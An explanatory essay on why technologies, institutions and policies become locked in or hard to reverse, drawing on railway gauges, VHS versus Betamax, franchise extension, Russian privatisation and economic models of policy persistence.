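New railway lines nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they would join, even when their engineers preferred another width. In Arthur's model every adopter benefits from every earlier one, but the increasing returns to a gauge were local. A railway in Spain gained nothing from matching one in Ohio, which is probably why the world did not end up with a single gauge. Six gauges were in widespread use in North America by the 1870s, and Australia and Argentina each still have three regional standards. *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) uses American railroad gauges as one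 example of markets that did not simply settle on one standard.

Many railways did change gauge. In North America a common gauge followed quickly once long-distance traffic grew, because companies merged into larger systems or cooperated, as the southern companies did when they converted together in 1886. Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its wider gauge in 1892, after more than half a century. The barriers in Arthur's model are final because each person chooses alone and only once, whereas railway companies could choose again and agree to do it together.

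Spain has not converted its older network. Its gauge became more of a nuisance as trade with the rest of the European Union grew, but when Puffert wrote, estimates put the cost of converting at $5 billion. He finds that breaks of gauge have lasted mainly where a region had built a large network in an unusual gauge before anyone saw the value of connecting with its neighbours.

Railway gauge conversions went only towards one of the earliest gauges. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where railways have escaped the effects of their early history. Railways have been able to change to a neighbour's standard, sometimes quickly, but none seems to have changed to the gauge that engineers would choose today.

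### Britain's small coal wagons

British railways carried coal in small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them as "silly little bobtailed carriages". Sidings, terminals and other equipment suited the small size, so the wagons were hard to replace a few at a time.

Puffert reports that two historians disagreed about whether the wagons were inefficient. Van Vleck argued that small deliveries suited coal users, who would otherwise have needed expensive road transport. Scott later found that few users benefited from small deliveries, and estimated that modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment.

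Collieries owned many of the wagons, and the rules required a railway either to carry these old wagons at fixed rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways would also have saved little until they had replaced a large proportion of the wagons. So replacing them was good for the country but unprofitable for the companies that would have had to pay for it. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the collieries, and replacement soon followed.

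Coal wagons are the strongest of these cases against Liebowitz and Margolis, who accept that history can leave people with something they would not choose afresh, but doubt that people keep an inferior arrangement when fixing it would cost less than keeping it. The wagons seem to come close to a counterexample, though Puffert notes that nobody has worked out what changing the ownership and the rules would have cost. Nationalisation also changed many other things at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from putting the wagons under one owner. Still, the wagons themselves were no harder to replace in 1948 than in 1915; the difference was that one owner could now decide to replace them.

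A shock from outside can also end lock-in. Farmers can control pests with chemicals or with insects that eat the pests, but spray drifting from a neighbour's field kills the helpful insects, so a whole district has to change together. Cowan and Gunby found that one method could stay established in an area until a new pest arrived or the old ones became resistant.

### VHS and Betamax

Company decisions, as well as chance, shaped the early lead in video recorders. Sony brought out its Betamax home recorder in 1975, and JVC, a smaller Japanese company, followed with VHS in 1976. Neither machine could play the other's tapes. Betamax had 58% of the market from 1975 to 1977. Its share of the two formats' production then fell to 40% in 1978, 20% in 1984 and less than 1% in 1988. Betamax production grew every year until 1984, so for several years the format was losing while its sales were still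 rising.

Cusumano, Mylonadis and Rosenbloom (1992), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Mass-Market Dynamics*, trace VHS's victory over Betamax to a few decisions made between 1974 and 1977. Sony started preparing its factories before it asked other companies to adopt Betamax, so it could no longer change the design easily. It turned down Hitachi's request for a licence in 1975 and refused to make recorders for other companies to sell under their own names.

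JVC, by contrast, looked for partners before it had finished the design, and supplied finished machines to companies that could not yet make their own. It also let partners help improve the format. By early 1977, Hitachi, Sharp, Mitsubishi and JVC's parent company, Matsushita, supported the format.

Matsushita's support mattered most because the company could build so many machines. In 1978 it could produce about 100,000 recorders a month, while all the Betamax makers together could produce 65,000.

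Playing time also mattered. The first Betamax recorded for one hour and the first VHS for two. Sony caught up within five months, but then the American company RCA asked for a machine that could record a whole football game. Matsushita assigned 70 engineers to the problem and doubled the time to four hours in two months. Sony did not pass four hours until March 1979. Once RCA had chosen VHS, General Electric and several other American brands quickly followed, because they expected RCA's choice to become the leading format.

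Video rental shops reinforced VHS's lead over Betamax, but Cusumano and colleagues found that this happened late. More VHS owners meant more VHS films in the shops, and more films meant more VHS owners. Arthur suggested that this feedback decided the contest, and many people believe it did. But in the late 1970s three quarters of American video recorder owners bought no recorded tapes, and tape sales and rentals took off only from about 1982, when VHS already had more than 70% of production. Cusumano and colleagues think VHS would probably have won in the long run without the rental shops, but that the shops ensured Betamax did not survive even as a minority format.

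Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS won because buyers wanted its longer playing time. They also deny that Betamax was the better system for home users, and Puffert accepts their evidence on this. Cusumano and colleagues thought neither format had a lasting advantage in features or price, though Betamax's picture may have been slightly better. On any of these views, VHS is a poor example of an inferior technology winning by luck.

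It is a better example of a self-reinforcing lead, though it is not certain how final the lead was. *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization* (Park, 2004) simulated the American market under different conditions and found no "critical mass" beyond which the outcome was irreversible. In Arthur's model, a barrier is a point of this kind.

### Why commitment attracts adopters

The American brands that followed RCA only needed to believe that other companies would choose VHS, even if they did not think it was better. David had already argued, writing about keyboards, that a system can win simply because buyers expect it to.

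In the mid-1980s, Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modeled the move from an old technology to a new one, with users deciding one after another. If everyone knows that the others would like to switch, the first user can switch, confident that the rest will follow. If users are unsure of each other's preferences, each may wait for someone else to move. This lack of information can keep them all on the old technology even though they would all prefer the new one.

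This gives companies a reason to influence what people expect. Shapiro and Varian (1999) say in *The art of standards wars* that such contests are especially bitter where customers care a lot about compatibility. In the lecture slides *Standards wars*, Varian (1998) lists early moves to shut out a rival and managing expectations among the tactics in the contest over 56K modems, which connected computers over telephone lines. The slides also mention AM stereo radio, which the car industry invested in but radio stations did not. Listeners needed both a stereo receiver and a station broadcasting in stereo, so one side's investment was of little use without the other's.

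Building a factory for a format is more convincing than announcing that the format is the future, because the factory's owner loses money if the format fails. Matsushita's capacity of 100,000 recorders a month gave distributors a good reason to think it would not abandon VHS the following year. A commitment can therefore attract adopters because it is costly to reverse, and a supplier that keeps its options open may look less reliable.

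Sony had also committed itself visibly, by preparing its factories first, but this did not help because it showed possible partners that Sony would go ahead on its own terms whether or not they joined. JVC committed itself to its format but let its partners help shape it. That made joining less risky for them, and the format became one that hardly anyone could avoid.

Sony began making VHS recorders in 1988, but JVC's victory was incomplete. According to NYU Stern's teaching case on the contest, JVC did not earn much on its investment because it had shared the technology so openly. JVC had given up much of its control over VHS to make it the standard, which suggests that a company can sometimes lock others into a standard only by limiting how dependent they become on the company itself.

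### Adapters and other ways out

An adapter lets someone use one standard with equipment or partners that use another. It reduces what people lose by leaving and sometimes removes the need for a single standard. Varian's 1998 slides list three incompatible digital standards for mobile phones in the United States, with about 5 million, 2.5 million and 1 million users. The phones could not use each other's networks, but the networks were connected, so customers could call people who had chosen differently and had much less reason to care what everyone else had bought.

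*Winners take some* (2013) argues that conversion between digital formats is often cheap and perfect, which allows several formats to coexist. Makers sold several kinds of memory card for cameras and other devices, along with converters, and no single kind took over the market as VHS did. When conversion loses nothing, the number of other users matters less. In Arthur's terms, this moves the barriers further apart. If each technology gained only 0.1 for every ten adopters instead of 1, lock-in would require a lead of 201 and take about 40,000 adoptions on average.

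A new product can also include the adapter. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that many people left Microsoft's DOS operating system for Windows, another Microsoft product, although critics had described DOS as a case of lock-in. Unlike moving to an Apple Macintosh, moving to Windows didn't require throwing out the old hardware. This supports their view that markets can escape an old standard, but it also shows that the escape was easiest when the successor let users keep what they already had.

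Adapters make it cheaper to leave a standard, but also cheaper to stay with it. As long as refitted cars and third rails worked tolerably, each American railroad had less reason to pay for a full conversion.

If a dominant company doesn't want to provide an adapter, a government can require one. Third Bit's *Setting the Standard* (2026) gives the example of phone number portability rules, which make telephone companies let customers keep their numbers when they change provider. Before these rules, customers who left had to tell everyone they knew about their new number. The European Union's Digital Markets Act tries to do something similar for messaging by requiring large services to work with others. Third Bit thinks the Act's success will depend on technical details that are still in dispute, and on enforcement, which companies have resisted in the past. Any network can handle a phone number,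 but a messaging service has many features that a reluctant company could make work badly for outsiders. The law may therefore create a right to leave without making it much easier to do so.

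## Why do people who could keep their options open choose permanence?

Permanence is often a by-product of choices made for other reasons. Nobody who learned to type in 1890 was trying to choose a keyboard for the next century. But people also choose permanence on purpose, even when they could have something easy to drop later. Whether this makes sense depends on what they lose by giving up the option to reverse course and what they gain by binding the people who come after them.

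### What an exit is worth

Suppose a town can adopt a scheme that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and the only way to find out is to try it. If the scheme is permanent, it is worth 0 on average. If the town can drop it as soon as the result is clear, the town gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so the scheme is worth 5 on average, minus whatever the town gives up to keep that option. Economists use the term "option value" for what people gain by being able to change course after learning more.

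Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an early version of this argument in 1974, about preserving the natural environment, and Claude Henry published another that year. *Capital-Intensive Projects Induce More Effort Than Labor-Intensive Projects* (Glazer and Proost, 2008) summarises the lesson that, under some conditions, an executive who expects better information soon should delay a costly, irreversible step.

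An exit is worth less to people who are sure of the result. If the chance of the good result were 90%, the permanent scheme would be worth 8 and the droppable one 9, so the exit would add only 1. It would add nothing if the town learned nothing from the trial or carried on regardless. So overconfidence alone can lead to permanence. A town that believes the chance is 90% will refuse to give up 2 for an exit, even if the true chance is 50% and the exit is worth 5.

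### What binding a successor is worth

Glazer (1989), in *Politics and the choice of durability*, gave a reason to choose permanence that does not depend on confidence in the project. Voters cannot control what later voters will do, so they will favour a durable version of a programme if they are unsure that those voters will keep it going.

Suppose a project gives today's voters a benefit of 6 in each of two periods. They can buy a version that lasts one period for 3 and hope the next voters renew it, or buy one that lasts both periods for 7. If renewal is certain, the short version has a net benefit of 2 × (6 − 3) = 6 and the durable one 12 − 7 = 5, so today's voters choose the short one. If the chance of renewal is only 50%, the short version's expected net benefit falls to 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, while the durable one's is still 5. Today's voters do better with the durable version whenever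 the chance of renewal is below two thirds.

The durable version costs 1 more than two short ones, and today's voters pay the extra only to take the decision away from the next voters. Commitment value is what present decision-makers gain by binding later ones. If the next voters would have refused to renew, they presumably value the project at less than 3, yet today's voters have spent 4 more than the cost of one short version to give it to them.

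In the lecture *Commitment Problems in Government*, Glazer (2021) describes evidence from the US states. Glazer and Uppal used term limits to measure the effect of turnover among legislators. When turnover rose by 25 percentage points, as is typical in states with term limits, capital spending rose by 0.2 percentage points of state income, which is fairly large against an average of about 1%. In an older study, Crain and Oakley found that states with unusually volatile electorates had about 4.4% more public capital per person, and that states with unusually stable party control had 0.8% less. Both results fit the theory. But they also found 1.5% more public capital in states that let governors serve unlimited terms, even though those governors should have had less need to bind a successor.

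Turnover might also favour durable projects for a reason unrelated to binding anyone. Glazer and Proost compare light rail, whose planners must fix the routes before the line is finished, with buses, whose routes a city can change at any time. A mayor who builds a light-rail line has to plan it properly at the start or never, while a mayor with buses can leave improving the routes to the next mayor, who may do the same. Capital projects may therefore get more effort, which gives a central government that cares about results a reason to pay for them. They expect term limits to strengthen this bias towards capital projects, so we cannot tell which explanation is right from a finding that turnover goes with more construction.

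Federal transport funding in the US has strongly favored construction. In 1988, the government offered states 90% of the cost of completing and rebuilding interstate highways and up to 75% of the cost of major rail and subway systems, but no corresponding subsidy for maintenance. Glazer and Proost think local voters may prefer this because a later government could cancel an operating subsidy or attach stricter conditions to it, but would find it much harder to take back a road.

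### Who gets the benefit

The people who decide now get the commitment value of a permanent arrangement, because it secures the future they want even if they lose the next election. The option value of a reversible one goes largely to later decision-makers, who will know more and can reverse the decision.

In the first example, suppose keeping the exit costs 2, and the result of the scheme will not be clear until after the next election. The official who has to pay for the exit has a 30% chance of still being in office then. If officials care only about results during their own time in office, this one values the exit at 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and will not pay for it, though it is worth 5 to the town. Later officials would have paid, but they cannot take part in the decision.

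Real officials are not that selfish. Glazer and Proost assume that a mayor still cares about a project after leaving office, perhaps as a resident or as a homeowner whose property value depends on good public services. The more officials care about what happens after they leave, the closer they come to valuing the option to exit the project as the town does.

People can also prefer permanence because someone else could use the flexibility against them. Suppose a resident values a new metro line at 2, but thinks there is a 60% chance that a later council will move the route next to their house, which they value at −4. The line is then worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 4 = −1.6 to them, so they vote against it. If the council could make the route permanent, they would vote for it. The flexible line might still be better for the city as a whole, since a later council could respond to what it learned. The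 usual calculation of option value assumes that the person who holds the option wants the same things as the person who bears the consequences, and in politics they often don't.

### Other ways to bind a successor

Building to last is only one way to limit a successor. In 1989, the economists Torsten Persson and Lars Svensson argued that a stubborn conservative who expects a free-spending successor could run a budget deficit to leave behind debts that limit what the successor can spend. Glazer and Proost mention a similar argument that politicians who want to keep later spending low may choose a wasteful tax, because each pound raised for that spending then does more damage.

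Politicians can also change who the later voters are. In his lecture, Glazer mentions James Curley, a mayor of Boston, when discussing policies extreme enough to make people move away. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2001 that a majority may favour policies that increase its size or future power, even if they make the country poorer.

Saint-Paul, Ticchi and Vindigni (2012), in *A Theory of Political Entrenchment*, model a left-wing party that uses policy in this way to protect itself against a later swing in opinion. The party does so only if holding office is rewarding enough. Low-skilled citizens may vote for it even though they expect this, and in some cases the party would gain by promising before the election not to do it. A right-wing party could also use policy this way.

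These theories are hard to test because a politician who wants a policy and one who wants to entrench it may do the same thing. A government that builds a railway may be binding its successors, or it may just think the country needs a railway. The evidence is better when the people involved explained their reasons at the time, or when they accepted a worse policy because it would last.

### Promises that someone could take back

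People also bind themselves to persuade others to rely on their promises. If a government can withdraw a promise without consequences, others will not rely on it much. Delfgaauw describes the resulting trade-off in climate policy, where citizens and firms often have to invest years before they see any benefit. A government that wants them to invest has to choose between committing itself and staying flexible.

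The same applies to threats. When Californians complained about smog, the car companies said the problem needed more research but did little. In 1955 they agreed to share any patents on emissions equipment free of charge, so none of them could profit from inventing it. A strict standard might not have helped, because if no car could meet it, the state would have had to stop new car sales, which nobody would have expected it to do. In 1963 California passed a law that made emission controls compulsory one year after the state certified two practical devices at a reasonable cost. Equipment manufacturers, who stood to profit, began developing them, and in 1964 the car companies announced that they would install controls. Glazer uses the case to show how a government can overcome its own lack of credibility. The law worked partly because the state would have to ban cars only after someone had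 shown that the car companies could comply.

Credibility can also explain why bad arrangements last. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), describing the work that won Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize, traces the persistence of inefficient institutions to a commitment problem. For example, a ruler might be willing to give up power in return for a pension, but nobody could then make the new government pay it.

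### Extending the vote

The best-known argument of this kind concerns the right to vote. Most Western countries gave the vote to poorer men in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and taxes and public spending on the poor then grew. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich, who had a monopoly on power, agreed to this because they feared revolution and a promise of money would not have been enough to prevent one.

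In one model of why the rich extend the vote, a poor majority can overthrow the rich only at certain times, when unrest makes a revolution possible. At those times the rich will pay the poor to stay calm, but the poor know the rich will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes. The vote is a more lasting concession because poor voters can then set taxes themselves every year.

Suppose the rich can transfer at most 10 a year to a poor family, and a revolution would bring the family 6 a year for good, since it would destroy some of the country's wealth. The rich make transfers only when revolution threatens. If the danger arises in one year out of ten, the family can expect only about 1 a year from transfers, so it is better off revolting. If the danger arises in eight years out of ten, it can expect about 8 a year and has no reason to revolt. With the vote, it would get 10 every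 year. The rich would lose everything in a revolution, so they extend the vote when the danger is rare and rely on temporary transfers when it is frequent.

Surprisingly, this implies that a well-organised working class is less likely to win the vote, because it is a constant threat and so can trust the rich to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state before full democracy. Full democracy came only in 1919, after defeat in the First World War. Britain and France had weaker labour movements and extended the vote earlier.

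Acemoglu and Robinson's evidence for Britain is mainly the unrest before each reform. Riots and protests preceded the Reform Act of 1832, and riots in Hyde Park in July 1866 preceded the Act of 1867, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. They think the threat of revolution was the main reason for extending the vote to poorer people, but they accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably contributed too, especially to votes for women.

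Acemoglu and Robinson's argument depends on the vote being hard to take back, which they assume in their model. Their historical account includes an exception. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, a law of 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. They reply that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is relatively difficult to exclude them. This seems true of many countries, but it means that the vote may become a firm commitment only after people have had time to organise to defend it, and the French voters of 1849 had about a year.

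The 1832 Act also fits the model poorly. It raised the electorate to 813,000 and left about 23 million people without the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson say in a footnote that giving the vote to part of the population has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters. The 1867 Act, which made working-class voters a majority in every urban constituency, fits much better. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that adding a middle class to the model could account for gradual reform.

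They also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who led the 1832 reform, as saying he wanted to prevent the necessity of revolution. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that the quotation joins statements from two different occasions, neither of which was Grey's introduction of the bill. Osborne also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a wholesale change to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, and not an uprising. On this reading, Grey offered a small reform hoping that nobody would demand a large one, which is close to the opposite of a commitment to future redistribution. Osborne's point removes a piece of evidence about motives, but it doesn't change the fact that there were riots, with more in October 1831 after the House of Lords rejected the second version of the bill.

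The formal argument was also flawed, because patient families who were sure of getting the vote at the next crisis might accept a payment in this one, and the rich would then gain by putting off reform. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) published a correction to the paper, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on their correction, treats democratisation as a matter of degree instead of a single step. The idea that people value the vote because it outlasts the crisis holds up fairly well against these criticisms, but the claim that this is why Britain extended the vote in 1832 does not.

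### Russian privatisation

The people who ran Russian privatisation said openly that they were trying to make it permanent. In October 1991 Anatoly Chubais took charge of the agency responsible for state property. By July 1994, the government had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70% of Russian industry, into joint-stock companies.

Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) made the political argument in *Privatizing Russia* while the programme, which drew on some of their ideas, was under way. They thought state firms were inefficient because politicians used them for political ends, such as keeping people in jobs. They expected privatisation to make this more expensive and to create owners who would oppose government interference. They wanted it to be fast because a slow programme would bring people few benefits and so win little support. They also thought that slowing an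 already difficult process would stop it altogether.

In PBS's 2000 interview *Anatoly Chubais*, Chubais said that until 1997 privatisation was a way of fighting the Communists and not an economic process, and that he believed there was "no way back". According to the Carnegie Endowment, he conceded on another occasion that his methods could be called "Bolshevik-style", meaning quick and without public support. An adviser who pressed for speed wrote in The Moscow Times (2010) that the aim was to get the programme going before its opponents could mobilise. World Bank evaluators report that reformers felt they had to act fast to keep the Communists from returning.

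The reformers made concessions to privatise quickly. Chubais disliked the idea of letting each company's workforce choose a scheme that gave it 51% of the shares, but he allowed it because managers and workers could otherwise have blocked the sale. State managers got about a fifth of the shares in the big companies and employees some 40%, while only 22% went to the public at voucher auctions. In 1995, with an election approaching, the government began the "loans for shares" programme, in which a few bankers and industrialists obtained some of the country's most valuable companies at very low prices. In PBS's *Russia's Reform Compromise*, the former acting prime minister Yegor Gaidar said the deals were an attempt to create powerful people with a vital interest in keeping the Communists out. He said that this had badly hurt the reformers in Yeltsin's second term, but he could not convince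 himself that risking a Communist victory would have been better.

Grigory Yavlinsky, a liberal rival, answered that the reforms were increasing support for the Communists by making people poorer, and that the government could have given property to millions of people instead of a few friends. If he was right, the haste helped to create the danger that seemed to justify it. It is hard to know how likely a reversal was, because the designers' case depends on what the Communists would have done in office, which was never tested.

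Another objection is that the sale was hard to reverse but left the new owners insecure. Joseph Stiglitz, the World Bank's chief economist from 1997 to 2000, argued that they expected a later government to question how they had got their companies, so they moved money abroad instead of investing it. Hoff and Stiglitz (2004) model this argument in *After the Big Bang?*. Each owner either builds up a company or strips its assets. Builders want courts that protect property and asset strippers would rather not have them, so such courts become less likely as more owners strip assets. In their numerical example, every owner would be better off building under the rule of law than stripping without it, but in the only stable outcome two thirds of them strip, and the chance of getting the rule of law is one in nine.

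There is some evidence for this. Between 1995 and 2001, more than $15–20 billion of capital left Russia each year, about 5% of GDP. In a 1999 survey, 75% of firms in Russia and three other former Soviet countries said they were not confident that the legal system would uphold their contract and property rights. But the model leaves out a good deal, and Hoff and Stiglitz themselves list other causes, including the hyperinflation of 1992–93, a history of corruption and abundant natural resources. In 2003, before the model appeared, Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman argued that Russia's weak protection for investors was typical of middle-income democracies, and of the United States in parts of the nineteenth century. Hoff and Stiglitz dispute the American comparison because legal historians describe property rights and courts there as much more secure than Russia's. Stiglitz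 preferred the slower path of countries such as Poland, but Yavlinsky pointed out that Eastern Europe had replaced its political leaders, while most of Russia's leaders were former senior Communists.

Chubais's forecast was half right. Russia did not return to a planned economy, but in 2004 the state forced the sale of the oil company Yukos's main production unit, which soon passed to a state-owned company. Private ownership in general was hard to undo, but the state could still take property from a particular owner. Owners would not invest until their own claims were secure, and privatizing quickly could not give them that security.

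### When permanence puts people off

The same reasoning can lead people to prefer an exit. If a joint project is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 to a partner, and joining costs 1, the partner will refuse a permanent agreement but accept one that they can leave if the project goes badly. Governments that feared being locked in insisted on a limited first term for Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, and for the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. So a commitment attracts partners who fear that the other side will leave, but puts off those who fear being unable to leave themselves. Many partners have both fears, which is probably why so many contracts combine a fixed term with a way out.

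Glazer points out that companies may avoid durable investments when they expect government policy to change. A factory, for example, might lose its value under new rules. Voters in the 1989 argument respond to an uncertain future in the opposite way, by building something that their successors cannot cancel. More political turnover could therefore mean more durable public projects and fewer durable private ones.

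Governments can also build too little. Callander and Raiha (2017), in *Durable Policy, Political Accountability, and Active Waste*, model repeated elections in which policies outlast a single term. They find that a government accountable to voters invests too little and deliberately wastes money on projects it never carries out, even though the politicians are honest and competent and the voters are not short-sighted. They say both results match evidence on infrastructure in Western democracies. Durability could discourage investment because a finished bridge will still be there whoever wins the next election, so it gives voters little reason to keep the government that built it.

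## Why is a policy hard to withdraw once it has begun?

A policy can become hard to withdraw even if it leaves nothing physical behind. *How long do policy changes matter* examines more than 800 state policies that American voters decided in close referendums since 1900. A measure that passes with 50.5% of the vote has almost the same support as one that fails with 49.5%, so comparing such measures gives a fairly good estimate of the effect of adoption itself. Passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points.

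Old laws may have lasted because they are popular, as Levinson and Sachs pointed out about homicide laws, but popularity can't explain this result, because the narrow losers were about as popular at the time. Still, the gap is 40 points rather than 100, so later voters and legislators must have repealed many of the narrow winners or adopted many of the narrow losers. The comparison also doesn't show why adoption matters so much.

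### A firm that changes its business for a tariff

The usual explanation is that the people who benefit from a policy form a group to defend it. Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, thought this left out the main point, which is what introducing the policy changes. If farmers can organise well enough to keep a subsidy, they could presumably have organised well enough to get it in the first place, and they would have it today whether or not an earlier government had introduced it.

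Coate and Morris argue that a policy is hard to withdraw because people spend money to take advantage of it and can't get that money back. Their model has one firm, two periods and an official who can be swayed by political contributions. The figures here are invented but meet all the model's conditions. The firm can make goods for export, which earn it 10 a year, or goods that compete with imports, which earn 5 a year without a tariff and 16 with one. Switching between the two costs the firm 2 each time. The tariff costs the public 15 a year. The official will enact it only if the firm pays at least as much as the country as a whole would lose.

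If the firm is still exporting when the second year begins, a tariff would raise its earnings from 10 to 14 after the cost of changing over, so it would pay up to 4 for the tariff. The public would lose 15 and the firm would gain 4, a net loss of 11 for the country, so the firm's offer is too small and there is no tariff.

If a tariff in the first year has already led the firm to change over, the firm earns 16 with the tariff and 8 without it, because it would have to pay 2 to go back to exporting. It would therefore pay up to 8 to keep the tariff, which is more than the country's loss of 7, so the tariff stays. The firm's highest offer has risen by 4, twice the switching cost, because it no longer has to pay to change over and would have to pay to change back.

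If there is a tariff in the first year, a firm that expects this will change over that year, since it makes 23 over the two years (after paying 7 to the official) instead of 20. Without a first-year tariff, it would make only 12 by changing over, so it keeps exporting. There is a tariff in the second year only if there was one in the first. If changing over cost nothing, the firm would offer 6 wherever it started and the official would want 9, so the tariff would end on time.

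This can also stop a useful temporary policy from starting. Suppose the new business brings the public a benefit of 16, but only in the first year, perhaps because it trains workers for other firms. One year of the tariff would leave the public 1 better off and the firm 2 better off. But everyone can see that the tariff will remain in the second year, when it will cost the public another 15 with no further benefit. An official who expects to lose the next election over it will refuse to introduce the tariff, and both the public and the firm will lose the first-year gains.

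The mechanism can also make the removal of a policy permanent. Coate and Morris consider a lender, such as the World Bank, that offers a government a loan if it goes without a tariff for a while. The firm moves into exports, and when the condition ends it no longer cares enough about the tariff to pay for its return.

The result depends on the public being unable to lobby. With these figures, the public would lose 15 from the tariff and the firm would pay at most 8 to keep it, so an organised public could outbid the firm. If there are several firms, each may leave the lobbying to the others, and the tariff may lapse. Coate and Morris also assume that voters can't respond by electing an official who is harder to influence.

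Coate and Morris also mention explanations that don't depend on investment. One is that people may fight harder to keep something than they fought to get it, which could apply to a tax cut with an expiry date or an AI model that its users have grown attached to. Coate and Morris find this plausible in some cases but point out that it is hard to say in general what people will come to regard as already theirs. Their own explanation is easier to test because it predicts that policies will last longer where people have invested more money in them.

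### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

Adopting a policy can also change what people know. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) asked why voters might reject a reform that would benefit most of them.

In their example, scaled up to 100 voters, 60 people work in a sector that will lose from the reform and 40 in one that will gain. The reform would make each of those 40 better off by 0.2, along with 20 of the 60, who will move successfully into the gaining sector. The other 40 would each lose 0.2. Nobody knows which 20 will move successfully, so each of the 60 has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails even though it would benefit 60 of the 100 voters.

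If a government brought in the reform anyway, the 20 would find out that they had gained, and 60 people would then vote to keep it. Nobody in the example is afraid of risk or makes a mistake, and everyone knows from the start that a majority would end up better off.

Fernandez and Rodrik thought this could explain a pattern in how economies opened to trade. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments imposed reforms that business at first opposed and later defended more strongly than anyone else. The pattern fits their explanation, but it would also fit Coate and Morris's, since by then many firms would have invested in exporting. Opponents of an authoritarian government also had little chance to reverse its policies in the early years.

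Uncertainty can also get a bad reform adopted. In another of their examples, again scaled to 100 voters, 90 people don't know how they will fare. Twenty of them will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Each of the 90 therefore expects to gain 0.015 on average, and they all vote yes. Afterwards, the 70 know they have lost, and they have enough votes to repeal the reform.

Voters who wrongly accept a reform find out and can correct the mistake, but those who wrongly reject one learn nothing new and have no reason to vote differently next time. This favours whatever is already in place. A good reform may survive because its winners now know they have gained, but uncertainty about who would gain from a better reform then protects it from being replaced.

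A promise to compensate the losers does not easily fix this, even though in the first example the winners gain 12 in total and the losers lose only 8. Once the reform is in place, the 60 winners are a majority and no longer need the losers' votes, so they could vote to stop paying. The losers can foresee this, so they will not give much weight to the promise.

Ciccone's 2004 comment on Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* showed that uncertainty does not have to work against reform in their own trade model. People who have moved to the sector that gains will vote to keep the reform, including some who would have opposed it if they had known how much moving would cost them.

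For instance, a worker's wages might be worth 10 a year in either sector before a reform, and afterwards 8 in the worker's current sector and 13 in the other, with a moving cost of 7. Over two years, the worker would get 20 without the reform, 19 with the reform after moving, and 16 with the reform after staying put. A worker who knew all this would vote against the reform. But if it passes, the worker's best response is to move, and in the second year the worker will vote to keep 13 instead of going back to 10, even though the reform has left the worker worse off overall.

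Support for a policy after its adoption is therefore weak evidence that it was a good idea. Ciccone also built a version of the model in which moving costs nothing, so nobody has sunk any money by the second vote. In that version, uncertainty does work against reform, as Fernandez and Rodrik had claimed, but some of the reforms it blocks would have done more harm than good.

### Starting in stages

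If people reject reforms because they fear being stuck with a bad result, a government could offer them a way to stop. In *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty*, Dewatripont and Roland (1993) compared all-at-once reforms with gradual ones and found that gradual ones may be easier to start.

Voters may accept the first stage of a reform if they can stop after it, even if they would reject the whole reform at once. Dewatripont and Roland add that a government should order the stages so that the early ones build support for the later ones.

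But if a policy is easy to stop, people have less reason to build their plans around it. In the tariff example, suppose that changing over costs 4 instead of 2, and the firm is certain that the tariff will end after a year and that no payment could bring it back. Changing over and back would leave the firm with 18 over the two years, less than the 20 it gets from exporting, so it doesn't change over. Because the firm expected the tariff to end and didn't change over, no one defends the tariff, and it is easy to withdraw.

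The option to reverse a policy sometimes also makes it harder to adopt. Fernandez and Rodrik found that voters would accept some reforms if they were permanent but reject them if they expected a later vote to reverse them. Retraining for a new job may pay off over ten years but not over one, so workers who expect a quick reversal will not retrain, and they vote against the reform at the start. An exit therefore seems to help a policy get adopted when people mainly fear a bad result, and to hurt its chances when the benefits depend on people changing their working lives.

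A reform introduced in stages can end up more secure than a sudden one. When firms are unsure how a sudden reform will turn out, they may wait before investing, which leaves the reform with few defenders. Dewatripont and Roland found that a gradual reform may attract more investment in such cases, which makes it harder to reverse. A government can therefore begin with a policy that is easy to stop and end up with one that is entrenched, whether or not it planned to.

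### Medicaid and its voters

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for how a policy changes the way people think and act politically, as Jamila Michener explains in the Niskanen Center's *How Medicaid and Obamacare Drive Voting*. Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* reviewed several books on the subject in 1993. Policy feedback is difficult to measure because places that adopt a generous policy usually differ in other ways from those that don't.

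Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is an unusually good test. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 was meant to expand it in every state, but in 2012 the Supreme Court let each state choose, and only some took part when the expansion began in January 2014. Clinton and Sances (2017), in *The Politics of Policy*, compared counties in those states with similar counties in other states, before and after the expansion. Voter registration and turnout rose more in the expansion states, with the increase concentrated in counties where the most people were eligible. Registration rose by about 3% between 2010 and 2014, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Medicaid Expansions and Political Participation*.

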